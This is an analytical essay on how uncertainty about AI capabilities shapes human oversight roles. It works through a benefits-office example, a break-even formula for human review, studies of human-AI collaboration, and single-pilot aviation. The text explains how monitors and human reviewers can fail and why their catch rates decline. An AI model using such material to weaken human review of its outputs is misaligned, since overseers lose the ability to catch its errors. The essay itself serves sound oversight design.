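# How Uncertainty about AI Capabilities Shapes the Design of Human Oversight Roles

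## Human oversight roles and the kinds of uncertainty about AI capabilities

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the work people are assigned to monitor the system and step in, or check afterwards, to limit harm. Designers of automated systems must decide what that work will be and who will do it, and the decision depends partly on what the system can do, which is often disputed. Suppose a benefits office is about to sign a five-year contract for software that reads claims for housing support and decides whether to grant them. The office could have a caseworker approve every decision before it is sent, or it could let the software decide and check a sample of files each month. Approving every decision would spare claimants wrongful refusals if the software makes many mistakes. If it makes few, caseworkers would spend most of their time agreeing with it and would overturn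 some correct decisions. The office's only evidence of how well the software performs is the supplier's trial, and the supplier plans to replace the underlying model at least once before the contract ends.

### The roles

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) begins its working definition of oversight with the word "deliberate", meaning that an organisation has to name the people responsible, train them and give them a place in its structure. A caseworker who happens to notice an odd letter has done something useful but does not hold an oversight role.

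An oversight role is a defined human job in an automated system. Roles differ in what task the person does, what information they see, what authority they hold, and when they act.

| Role | Task | Information | Authority | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver (human in the loop) | Accept or refuse each decision the machine proposes | The case file and the machine's proposal | No decision takes effect without the approver's consent | Before each decision takes effect |
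| Supervisor (human on the loop) | Watch a machine that acts by itself and look for faults | Live displays, alerts, running totals | Can interrupt or override; otherwise the machine carries on | While the machine runs |
| Auditor | Examine past decisions, usually a sample | Logs, case files, later outcomes | Can have a decision corrected or the system changed | After decisions have taken effect |
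| Fallback operator | Do the work when the machine fails or reaches the edge of its competence | The unfinished case and the events leading up to it | Full charge of the task after the handover | At the handover, often at short notice |
| Setter of goals and limits | Decide what the machine is for, where its thresholds lie and which cases it may not touch | Test results, audit findings, policy | Binds the machine and the other roles, but decides no single case | Before operation and at each revision |

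The main difference between an approver and a supervisor is that an unanswered claim waits under an approver but goes through under a supervisor. One supervisor can therefore cover far more decisions than one approver, but the job is an odd one. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The problem is worse for fallback operators, whose work arrives only when something has already gone wrong. Yet a safe handover needs a person who already knows the situation, as Gaube and colleagues note.

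Oversight roles also differ in which outputs people check. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, summarises Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's talk on the forms that human involvement can take under the law. People may monitor every output or only selected samples, and they may do so always or only when an affected person asks. The benefits office could therefore review only the refusals that claimants contest, instead of drawing a sample. This would cost little, but it would miss every claimant who does not know how to complain.

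Most serious systems combine several oversight roles. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans. Radiologists review what the software flags and make the urgent decisions. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy after a system goes into use. Some uses may need no human oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) offer a text-adventure game as an arguable case, but they add that developers find it easy to call a product harmless without having thought about it.

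### Control and correction

Manheim and Homewood argue that writers on AI policy conflate control and oversight. They define control as operational activity that takes place before or while a system runs, including programmed limits, shutdown procedures and human approval of decisions. They use "oversight" in a narrower sense, for activity that either belongs to policy and governance or takes place after the fact, and that usually aims to detect failures, correct them or create incentives to prevent future ones. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to an act of control. If a team finds a fault before launch, for example, someone must still change the system or withhold it from release.

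On these definitions, the approver exercises control and the auditor exercises oversight. The supervisor does some of each, since the two authors class watching for faults as active oversight, while pressing the stop button is control. They concede that the line between control and oversight depends on what counts as the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line is an outside overseer if the system is the machinery, but part of the control loop if it is the whole factory. They leave that choice to management and ask only that managers record it.

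The distinction between control and oversight is still useful because they need different things to work. Control needs either limits specified in advance or a person who can judge each case in time. Oversight needs a way to notice failures, and if its purpose is repair, the harm must also be reversible. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment that it catches late. The benefits office can pay arrears to a claimant whom the software wrongly refused, but it cannot give back a flat lost in the meantime. When a wrong refusal could cause that kind of loss, auditing decisions afterwards is a poor substitute for having a person approve them first.

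Uncertainty about what an AI system can do most affects limits set in advance. Manheim and Homewood draw on control theory, in which a controller needs a known system and enough feedback from it. Engineers can meet that requirement for a fuel-injection pump, which runs too fast for any human to watch. Manheim and Homewood hold that if the context shifts, or nobody has bounded what the system may do, designers cannot write adequate limits and some human judgment has to stay in the process. An office that does not know what its software can do is therefore badly placed to write rules that would replace human approvers.

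Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, sorts the same roles differently, by whether the human could have changed the system's initial output. First-degree overseers could have, and their contribution is part of the decision itself. Examples are a doctor who weighs a diagnostic prediction and a content moderator who decides whether a flagged post stays up. Second-degree overseers come in after the initial output and can only correct it, through reviews, audits or appeals. Laux's example is the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Facebook and Instagram and in 2022 restored a post that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

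People still have a role in fully automated systems. Someone sets the probability of fraud at which a payment system rejects a card, and that judgment shapes every later rejection, although no one reviews individual payments. Laux would decide case by case whether developers who set such thresholds count as first-degree overseers. These developers act as setters of goals and limits, a role that is easy to overlook because they finish the work before any customer uses the system.

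Laux's scheme also shows designers that the two degrees of oversight fail in different ways. Both kinds of overseer may lack competence or have bad incentives, but they need different skills. A doctor working with a medical system needs medical knowledge and practice with the tool. An auditor of that system may not need a full medical education but may need advanced statistics to find bias in its recommendations. External auditors who want repeat commissions also have a reason to be lenient with the client, which a salaried caseworker does not have. The benefits office therefore cannot count on turning its approvers into auditors in the third year by changing their job titles.

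### From Fitts's list to stages of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines, a task they call function allocation, long before AI oversight became a concern. The usual starting point is a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's list of eleven statements comparing humans and machines. According to the list, humans are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. It says machines are better at responding quickly and forcefully, performing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively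 (including computation), and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator.

The 1951 report also set out four possible arrangements for future air traffic control: fully automatic control, automatic control with human monitoring, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and control by people with good data and displays. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulators, later placed arrangements of this kind on a scale of ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does the whole job by itself. The middle levels matter most for oversight. At the fifth level the computer acts if the human approves, at the sixth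 it leaves the human time to stop it, and at the seventh it acts and then reports what it did. These three levels correspond roughly to the approver, the supervisor and the auditor.

A single scale obscures the separate parts of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In the benefits office, the software might fetch tax and tenancy records with no human involved, work out the entitlement with very little checking, and only recommend a decision, which a caseworker then signs. Requiring staff to approve every decision covers only one of the four stages, so the office may still have left the gathering of evidence entirely to the machine. The paper's primary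 criteria for judging a design are its effects on the human (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill), and the automation's reliability is a secondary criterion.

All three schemes take the machine's abilities as known. Someone who uses Fitts's list must already know whether the person or the machine is better at each function. The ten levels describe how much a computer does, but not how well it does it. The four-stage model includes reliability, but the designer has to supply the figure. Fitts was aware of this limit. Both columns of his list refer to "present-day machines", and the report warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Later users mostly kept the list and dropped the warning. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation, but they count the rapid evolution of technology among the things it does not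 model. Newer methods of dynamic allocation let a task pass back and forth between person and machine, but typically in response to the operator's current workload rather than to improvements in the machine over several years.

People's opinions of how humans compare with machines have changed since the 1951 Fitts list. de Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and to 2,948 respondents recruited online in 103 countries. The respondents judged that machines now surpass humans in detection, perception and long-term memory, all areas in which Fitts had rated humans higher. A poll is weak evidence of what machines can do, since it records only beliefs, but designers rely on such beliefs when they have no measurements.

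Some critics go further and reject the comparison itself. Dekker and Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, attack the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses" and argue that automating a task changes the human work around it in ways designers seldom foresee. They would ask how to make automated systems work well with people, instead of who should do what. Their warning about side effects is fair, but their approach gives the benefits office little help in deciding whether to hire approvers. De Winter and Dodou make much the same complaint.

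### Four kinds of uncertainty

"We don't know what AI can do" can mean at least four things, and the office may be unsure about any of them while feeling confident about the others.

The office may not know what the system can do now. Capability means the best a system can do under given conditions, and it can vary a good deal with those conditions. Manheim and Homewood point out that a language model may be capable of outputs that its standing instructions or safety training normally hold back, and that a user can bring them out by altering the instructions or training the model further. Two competent evaluators could test the same model under different instructions and correctly report different abilities. The office has a milder version of this problem. If the supplier's trial used only claims from people with regular wages, nobody has yet found out whether the software can assess a self-employed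 claimant whose income changes every month.

Reliability, by contrast, is how often the system does the task correctly in actual use, including in unusual cases. Software that can assess a self-employed claim may still get one in twenty of them wrong. Gaube and colleagues name drift and failure in unexpected situations as causes of poor reliability. A tool that finds bleeding on head scans might pass its trial and then become less accurate as the hospital's patients or scanners change, even if the software stays the same. Testing before purchase can only partly establish reliability. The rest of the evidence has to come from records of use, which the office will not have when it chooses its oversight roles.

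Predicting what later systems will be able to do is not enough to predict which roles people will keep. The 1951 report stated that "no success has been attained in constructing a machine which can perform inductive reasoning". Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou could point to machine learning, and to computers that beat people at chess and, under certain circumstances, at recognising faces. Yet the same report predicted that human beings would have intensive duties in air navigation and traffic control "for a good many years to come", and de Winter and Dodou judged that this had held up. People were still doing this work even though machines had gained several of the abilities that the report's list credited to humans.

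People who agree about the direction of change can still disagree about its speed. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou listed how much machines had gained, but wrote in the same passage that the promises made for strong artificial intelligence in the 1960s remained unfulfilled. Two advisers to the office might both expect software to handle self-employed claims without review eventually, but one expects it in two years and the other in ten. Under a five-year contract, the first would recommend temporary approvers and the second would recommend permanent staff.

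The main reason to keep these questions apart is that each needs different evidence to settle it. Better tests can show what the present system can do, and a year of careful records can show how reliable it is, but neither can show what the supplier's next model will be like or when it will arrive. An office that treats all four questions as one general worry will probably order more testing, and may feel reassured by the results even if its main uncertainty was about one of the other questions.

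### Why a design contains a forecast

The two questions about the future matter mainly because the office cannot reassign people overnight. If it could, it could watch the software and change the roles as results came in. People need time to learn a role, and some roles need people whom the office does not yet employ, such as an auditor with statistical training. Approval also needs a screen that holds each decision and shows the caseworker the file behind it, so an office that bought a system without one cannot add approvers just by reassigning staff. Manheim and Homewood accordingly place the design of oversight at the requirements stage, before anyone builds the system, and report that some people want developers of the most advanced models to have it in place before training begins. Laux notes that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act also had developers identify oversight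 measures early, before a high-risk system went on the market.

Undoing a choice is also slow. Dropping a role saves money immediately, but restoring it means finding people who can still do the work or retraining those who can't. Fitts and his co-authors noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control. A caseworker who has not assessed a claim for three years may have lost skill in the same way.

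Whoever sets the oversight roles makes a forecast, even if no one writes it down. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose designers count on a person in the car who can take over in heavy rain or after a sensor failure. That plan fails if the operator starts using the car to carry children, who cannot take over, even though the car itself has not changed. In the benefits office, the forecast is about the software's error rate. A given human review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below a break-even rate. Hiring caseworkers to approve every claim for five years therefore makes sense only if the error rate will stay above break-even for most of that time. Buying the software with no approval screen assumes that the rate is already below break-even on the first day.

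## When a human overseer improves the result

A caseworker who approves claims prevents losses when she catches the software's mistakes and causes them when she overturns correct decisions, and the office pays for her time either way. The net value of reviewing one case, V, is therefore

V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·C − k

where p is the machine's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error, f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides, C is the cost of a wrong override, and k is the cost of the review. Review is worth having when V is above zero.

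Some hypothetical figures show how the terms compare. An error carries a loss of 100 units, a wrong override 20 and a review 0.5, and the reviewer overrides 3% of correct outputs. The table applies these figures to two versions of the software. The reviewer is assumed to catch a smaller share of the better version's errors because they are rarer and harder to spot.

| Software | Error rate (p) | Share caught (d) | Loss prevented | Harm from wrong overrides | Cost of review | V |
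|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker version | 5% | 60% | 3.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | +1.93 |
| Better version | 0.5% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.90 |

With the better version, the reviewer prevents 0.20 units of loss per case but causes 0.60, so the office would be worse off with her reviewing cases even if she worked for free.

Setting V to zero gives the break-even error rate, (f·C + k) / (d·L + f·C). If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, this rate is about 1.8%. If she catches only 40%, it rises to about 2.7%, so an office with weaker reviewers should stop using them at a higher error rate. The size of the loss from a wrongful refusal affects the break-even rate much more. If that loss were 1,000 units instead of 100, because people often lost their flats as a result, the break-even rate for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would fall to about 0.18%.

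*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives a shorter rule: review is worthwhile only if the machine's error rate exceeds r + c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review and c is the cost of reviewing. An office can estimate r by checking finished decisions, without separating the errors that reviewers missed from those they introduced. But r falls as the software improves, because fewer errors reach the reviewer. For the weaker version in the table, r is about 2.6% if a wrong override counts as a fifth of an error. An office that kept using that figure would stop reviewing once the software's error rate fell to about 3.1%, although review remains worthwhile until the rate falls to 1.8%.

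The formula also covers the other oversight roles, with different values. For an auditor, L is only the part of the loss that the office can still repair. For a supervisor, k is smaller than for an approver, but d is probably smaller too.

### Human and machine as failure detectors

Engineers have used similar calculations for some time. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares their expected values, weighting the cost or benefit of each outcome by its probability. A designer has to supply the probabilities that the person and the machine will each miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The other inputs, the prior probability of a failure and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, are the same for both.

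The review formula is a special case in which the "failure" is an error by the benefits software and the alternative to the approver is no review. The prior probability of failure is p, the approver's miss rate is 1 − d, and her false-alarm rate is f. Without an approver, no one catches errors or raises false alarms, so the expected cost per case is p·L. With her, it is p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·C + k. The difference between the two costs is V.

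When failures are very rare, whether a reviewer improves the result depends mainly on her false alarms. Suppose the software erred once in 10,000 claims. A reviewer who caught every error would save 0.01 units per case, but would lose 0.20 by wrongly overriding just 1% of correct decisions. Even a perfect record of catching errors is therefore not enough to justify adding a reviewer without a count of her false alarms.

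An office can have people review only some claims. It can choose which ones by the software's error rate on each type of claim, or on each individual claim if the software gives a trustworthy probability that its answer is correct. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with online participants who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without internet access, supplied a probability that each statement was true. When that probability was 50%, participants who saw it classified 62% of the statements correctly, which is better than chance. When the model was confident, they did worse than if they had simply followed it.

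The best design let the machine decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and sent the rest to people. In a second round of the experiment, this design classified 74.9% of statements correctly. People who saw the machine's assessment and decided every case themselves got 72.3% right, slightly less than the 73.3% that the machine achieved alone.

An August 2026 revision of the paper repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. This model alone is right on 86.4% of statements, and people deciding every case with its help would be right on 83.0%. The best mixed design now sends people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and its advantage over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The cost of having people check about one statement in seven may cancel that advantage. However, Agarwal and colleagues tested no new participants for this comparison.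 They assumed people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they had to the same probability in 2024. The participants were members of the public, and the best design might send professional fact-checkers a larger share of the statements.

Average accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A plausible reason is that the second gave better warning of its mistakes, so reviewers wasted less time on correct outputs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that an organisation with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the cases with the largest expected saving, so each additional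 review is expected to save no more than the one before.

### When uncertainty about the error rate matters

Suppose the office cannot tell which version of the software it is buying and considers the two equally likely. Review is then worth the average of +1.93 and −0.90, or +0.52 a case, so the office should hire approvers.

If the reviewer caught 60% of errors in both versions, the office could ignore the spread between its two estimates. With d fixed, V is linear in p, so only the average of p matters. An office certain that the error rate is 2.75% and an office that considers 0.5% and 5% equally likely would both value review at +0.57 a case. Even if experts disagreed strongly about the software, a manager who had to make one permanent choice would need only the average of their estimates.

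Averages are no longer enough when the catch rate d changes with the error rate p. Putting the average error rate (2.75%) and the average catch rate (50%) into the formula gives +0.29. The correct figure is +0.52, because the reviewer in this example catches the largest share of errors when errors are most common.

The value of d is likely to change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that human review "isn't a fixed safety multiplier", because detection depends on how common errors are and on reviewers' workload, incentives and information. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine was certain than when it was undecided.

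Checking AI output less as it improves can be reasonable rather than lazy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches an AI-written draft for an error and weighs the time spent searching against the time lost if an error is missed. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if it reaches a client. In that case, checking isn't worth the time if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, it makes sense to check less as the machine improves. By the model's formulas, the worker would find about 83% of errors when 5% of drafts are faulty, 58% at 2%, and only 15% at 1%.

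As long as some checking is worthwhile, a worker with accurate beliefs lets errors through at the same rate, 0.85% of drafts, however good the machine is. A better machine saves checking time but does not improve the finished work until it is good enough to need no checking. This exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors. Under a wider range of assumptions, someone who overestimates the machine will check no more than they should, and usually less.

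Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI system checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the briefs were wrong a tenth as often as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each one. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was given the true rate. Because nothing else about the task changed, the experiment isolates the effect of a mistaken belief, though it isn't direct evidence about people.

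Uncertainty also matters when the office can revise its choice. If it could learn the true error rate first, it would keep approvers for the weaker version, gaining 1.93 a case, and do without them for the better version, with no gain or loss. The average gain would be 0.97 a case, about 0.45 more than from hiring approvers without knowing the rate. At 20,000 claims a year, it would be worth spending up to 9,000 units a year to learn the rate.

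When there are only two possible versions, the office can cheaply find out which one it has by carefully auditing a sample of decisions. In a sample of 200, it would expect about ten errors from the weaker version and one from the better. If each audit cost ten times as much as a routine review, the sample would cost 1,000 units, which the office would recover within about 2,200 claims.

A real office faces a range of possible error rates, and showing that the true rate is below break-even takes longer. If a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Lijo would need 352 error-free drafts to show that checking is no longer worthwhile, and the benefits office, with its break-even rate of 1.8%, would need 164 error-free decisions. Even software with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass the benefits office's test only 44%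 of the time, because a single error means failure. The office could allow a few errors, but it would then need a larger sample.

An office also needs more evidence when it compares many possible rules for what to automate. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows that each additional rule makes the same pilot results a less reliable basis for choosing among them. Routine reviews can supply some of that evidence. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) divides a limited number of human checks among tasks where the AI's reliability is not yet known. Its algorithm learns from earlier checks and directs later ones to the tasks that need them most.

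The office can obtain the 0.45 only if it can act on what it learns. If it could not restore approvers after dismissing them, it would have to compare whole designs over time, not just the value of one review.

### The Model Mastery Lifecycle and its two kinds of error

The formula applies to a single point in time, but Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, describe how the human role might change as a machine improves at a task. They hypothesise four stages. At first the machine is clearly worse than a human expert, who supervises it. It then becomes useful enough to work with as a partner, though it is still worse than the expert. In the third stage, which they call the "zone of uncertainty", people disagree about whether the human or the machine is better. Finally, the machine works more or less alone, perhaps with light monitoring. They use the word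 "mastery" only when nobody disputes that the machine is better than human experts, as in chess.

More testing will not always end the dispute in the zone of uncertainty. Chignell and colleagues point out that standard accuracy measures do not settle it, because people disagree about how much harm different errors do and because humans and machines tend to make different ones. In the benefits office, two managers might accept the same audit, which finds a 5% error rate and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. One puts the loss from an error at 100 units, gets a V of +1.93 and keeps the approvers. The other puts it at 30, gets −0.17 and lets them go. Auditing another thousand files would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what the machine can do.

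For this zone, Chignell and colleagues recommend introducing AI in steps as it proves reliable, with tasks passing between person and machine according to the situation. They do not claim to offer a procedure for choosing roles, and say the field is not yet ready for one. The lifecycle is most useful as a reminder that an arrangement suited to one stage may be wrong for the next. It gives no dates for the stages and offers little help to a designer who cannot tell which stage a task has reached.

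Chignell and colleagues compare the decision to grant autonomy with a statistical test whose starting hypothesis is that the human should stay in the loop. An organisation commits a Type I error if it gives the machine autonomy too early and performance gets worse, and a Type II error if it withholds autonomy from a demonstrably better machine and performance suffers. Experts may recognise a machine's superiority too late, while less experienced users may assume it too early. Chignell and colleagues think that AI needs something like the caution of traditional statistics, in which a researcher must be very sure before rejecting the starting hypothesis. They add that avoiding Type I errors should not lead to too many Type II errors.

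Designers can use the formula to calculate how confident they should be before removing human approvers. In the benefits office, removing approvers from the weaker software loses 1.93 units a case, and keeping them on the better software loses 0.90. The office should therefore remove them once it is more than about 68% confident that it has the better version. Demanding 95% confidence would make sense only if the loss from granting autonomy too early were 19 times the loss from delaying it. That may well be true of a system that can kill people, but it is not true of every system, and the 95% convention from statistics does not distinguish between these cases.

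Lijo's model gives some support for caution. When the true error rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who underestimates it by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per task on average, including time lost to errors found later. Overestimating it by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. Below that break-even rate, however, checking isn't worthwhile, so underestimating the error rate loses no time and every minute of checking is wasted.

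### Where the formula can mislead

A reviewer's own skill at a task is weak evidence of d. A caseworker who assesses 90% of claims correctly by herself will not necessarily catch 90% of the software's errors, since a forged payslip that the software accepts may fool her too. The office has to measure d on errors the software actually makes.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, work out what shared evidence does to a person who takes advice from a machine. They define overlap as the fraction of the machine's information that the person already has. They then suppose that the person treats the machine's agreement as independent confirmation, and so counts the shared evidence twice. Take their illustrative case, in which the person's own information is as precise as the background knowledge about the question. The results depend heavily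 on the overlap:

- With an overlap of 45%, the person with the machine's advice does better than either alone until the machine's information is about 1.5 times as precise as the person's. After that, the machine does better by itself.
- With an overlap of 67%, a machine less than about 0.7 times as precise as the person makes the person's decisions worse. The combination is best only between that point and about 1.1 times.
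- With an overlap of 85%, the combination is never best. The person should decide alone until the machine becomes the more precise of the two, and then the machine should decide alone.

A person who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the machine's advice than without it, and would always add something to it. In this model, then, the only reason to remove the human is misuse of the advice, not a lack of useful knowledge. Amin and colleagues also show that better machines do not necessarily reduce the overlap, which stays about the same if each new machine uses the same pool of evidence. The benefits office could reduce it by giving the caseworker information that the software never sees, such as a telephone call with the claimant. The model concerns advice about an uncertain quantity, so its thresholds do not apply directly to approving or refusing claims.

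Adding software to direct the reviewer's attention can make d larger, but the software can then miss errors as well as the reviewer. *Systems with Human Monitors* treats a person and an automated monitor as two noisy detectors whose mistakes are partly correlated. It shows that designers usually set the monitor's alarm threshold to suit the monitor alone, which is not the best setting for the pair. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software-directed review in the American food-assistance programme. The software flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If reviewers corrected only 60% of flagged errors, AI-directed review would bring 17 jurisdictions to the study's target, compared with 21 if they corrected all of them. Failed corrections still take up reviewers' time. The software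 cannot detect some types of error, however well it detects the rest, so adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brings more jurisdictions to the target, between 24 and 27 in the same comparison.

The reviewer's skill can also change over time. Chignell and colleagues draw human ability as a nearly flat line, which is reasonable for a few years of ordinary practice but less so for a caseworker who no longer assesses claims herself. Suppose the software's error rate stays at 2.5% while her catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. V drops from +0.42 to −0.34, and the office might conclude that the software no longer needs review, even though it has not improved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software built and tested by AI, proposes regular practice without the machine to preserve skill, and planted faults to measure the catch rate over time. Both add to the work of review.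 Skill can also improve. In the model of Amin and colleagues, people who learn to weigh a machine's advice better remain useful alongside a more capable machine.

Rare catastrophes are harder to deal with because L is an average, and a few cases can dominate it. With the better software, review is worth −0.90 a case. If one error in a thousand caused a loss of a million units instead of 100, the average loss from an error would rise to about 1,100 units, and review would be worth +1.10 a case. Such errors would occur about five times in a million claims, so an office that handled 100,000 claims over its five-year contract would have a 61% chance of never seeing one. It would then have to base its decision about approvers on a number its own records gave no evidence for. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches catastrophic errors as often as ordinary ones, which nobody would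 have been able to check.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sets a separate maximum error rate for each critical kind of mistake. A system that exceeds any of them cannot run without review, however high its average score. The paper proves that no weighted average can enforce such limits, because good performance on other items can always offset failure on a critical one. However, showing that a system meets the limits takes a lot of evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a critical error occurs in fewer than one case in a thousand takes about 2,995 independent cases with no error, and more if the cases resemble one another, as invoices from one supplier do. For a limit of five in a million, it takes about 600,000 error-free cases. A single benefits office won't collect that many, so it has to rely on reasoning about how such errors could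 arise, or have a person check the claims where they would do the most harm. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, and a designer might reasonably prefer one that gives more weight to the worst outcome.

Some objections to automation do not depend on the size of L. The formula allows enough saved time to outweigh any error. A law firm rejects that trade when it refuses to file a document with an untraceable citation, however much time filing it would save. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes such a refusal as a choice about which errors may be traded against other gains. A different objection is that a claimant is owed a decision by a human being, which someone can believe while accepting every number in the table.

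## Disagreement about present ability: keep the human until reliability is proven, or step back where machines do better

Two managers can accept the break-even calculation and still disagree about the software, because neither knows its true error rate or how many of its errors a reviewer would catch. They have to choose an arrangement before anyone finds out. One would keep the caseworkers until the supplier proves that the software is reliable without them. The other would ask for proof that the caseworkers help, and would let the software decide any type of claim on which it has outperformed them. The first position comes mainly from aviation and other safety engineering, and the second mainly from psychology and medicine.

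### Uncertainty as a reason to keep people

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, supports the first position with the principle that the human share of the work should grow with the uncertainty of the task. By uncertainty she means that nobody can determine the situation precisely, often because information is missing or poor. It can come from outside the system, like birds near an airport, or from inside it, like a failing sensor or an erratic operator. She sorts tasks into four levels, adding a top level to three from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen.

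| Kind of task | Example from flying | Cummings's view of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: a practised response to a visible error | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | Best candidate, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule: choosing a procedure and following it | Looking up the steps for an engine warning light | Possible, if the rules have a good record in testing |
| Knowledge: reasoning from a mental model when no procedure settles the matter | Deciding whether to land on a river or try for an airport | Machines can organise, filter and combine the data |
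| Expertise: using knowledge under widely different conditions | Judgement gained by handling many real system failures | Human reasoning is superior, with the machine as a teammate |

Machines do well at skill-based tasks, the lowest level, partly because people do badly at them. People struggle to pay attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and their muscles respond about half a second late. But even a skill-based task suits automation only if uncertainty is low and the sensors are good. Autopilots meet those conditions, but surgical robots did not in 2014, so surgeons still steered the instruments themselves. Cars at that time could already park themselves but could not reliably follow the gestures of a police officer directing traffic.

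Higher up the ladder, her main argument is that programs are brittle. An optimising program uses only the variables that its designers identified and could quantify. A route planner, for example, can send a driver towards an accident that nobody has entered into the system. Designers cannot list every relevant variable in advance, and testing the program on the ones they did list will not reveal the others. The benefits software might handle thousands of ordinary tenancies correctly and then refuse a claimant who fled her home without her papers, because it treats missing documents as a lack of entitlement.

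Cummings also has some evidence that human involvement can improve results. In an experiment where one operator ran several robots on a search task, letting the operator coach the automation gave results that were, in the best case, 50% better than leaving the automation to itself.

Cummings's ladder can show where a human is needed, but not whether the human on duty will cope. Two of her examples, both air accidents from 2009, illustrate this. The captain who landed a US Airways jet on the Hudson River made what the ladder classes as a knowledge-based decision under great uncertainty, while the aircraft's automation trimmed the plane and computed the ideal glide speed. When ice disabled the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, its pilots crashed it. Uncertainty was high in both cases, so the ladder assigns both to people. Cummings attributes the Air France crash to the pilots never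 having gained the necessary knowledge or expertise. An office that keeps caseworkers for its strangest claims therefore has to make sure that they have dealt with strange claims before.

Her description of what machines cannot do is now dated. She placed knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now", and illustrated the state of machine learning with a program that recognised cats with 15.8% accuracy. She also counted medical diagnosis as work for expert decision makers, but language models have since outscored doctors on written diagnostic cases. The principle about uncertainty does not depend on those examples, but anyone applying it today has to measure where a particular machine becomes unreliable rather than infer it from the ladder.

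### One pilot at the controls

Airliners are a demanding test of the first position, because automation already does much of the flying during the cruise. According to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an article in Bosnian, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to study flights with a single pilot. Airbus said the technology would be ready in some of its aircraft by 2025. The more modest proposal EASA examined would let one pilot fly for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. The pilot at the controls would supervise the automation, and the sleeping pilot would become a fallback operator.

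EASA's standard is that such flights must be at least as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. Nobody has to show that the second pilot helps. The researchers whom EASA commissioned, mainly at the Dutch and German aerospace centres, reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They give several reasons:

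- A pilot who falls ill usually has a colleague in the next seat. One simulation study suggested that the colleague notices after about 90 seconds on average. The available sensors are less accurate, above all when the pilot is only partly incapacitated.
- A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. This figure comes from earlier literature. The project's own experiment found no effect of sleepiness on how crews performed, but it had few participants.
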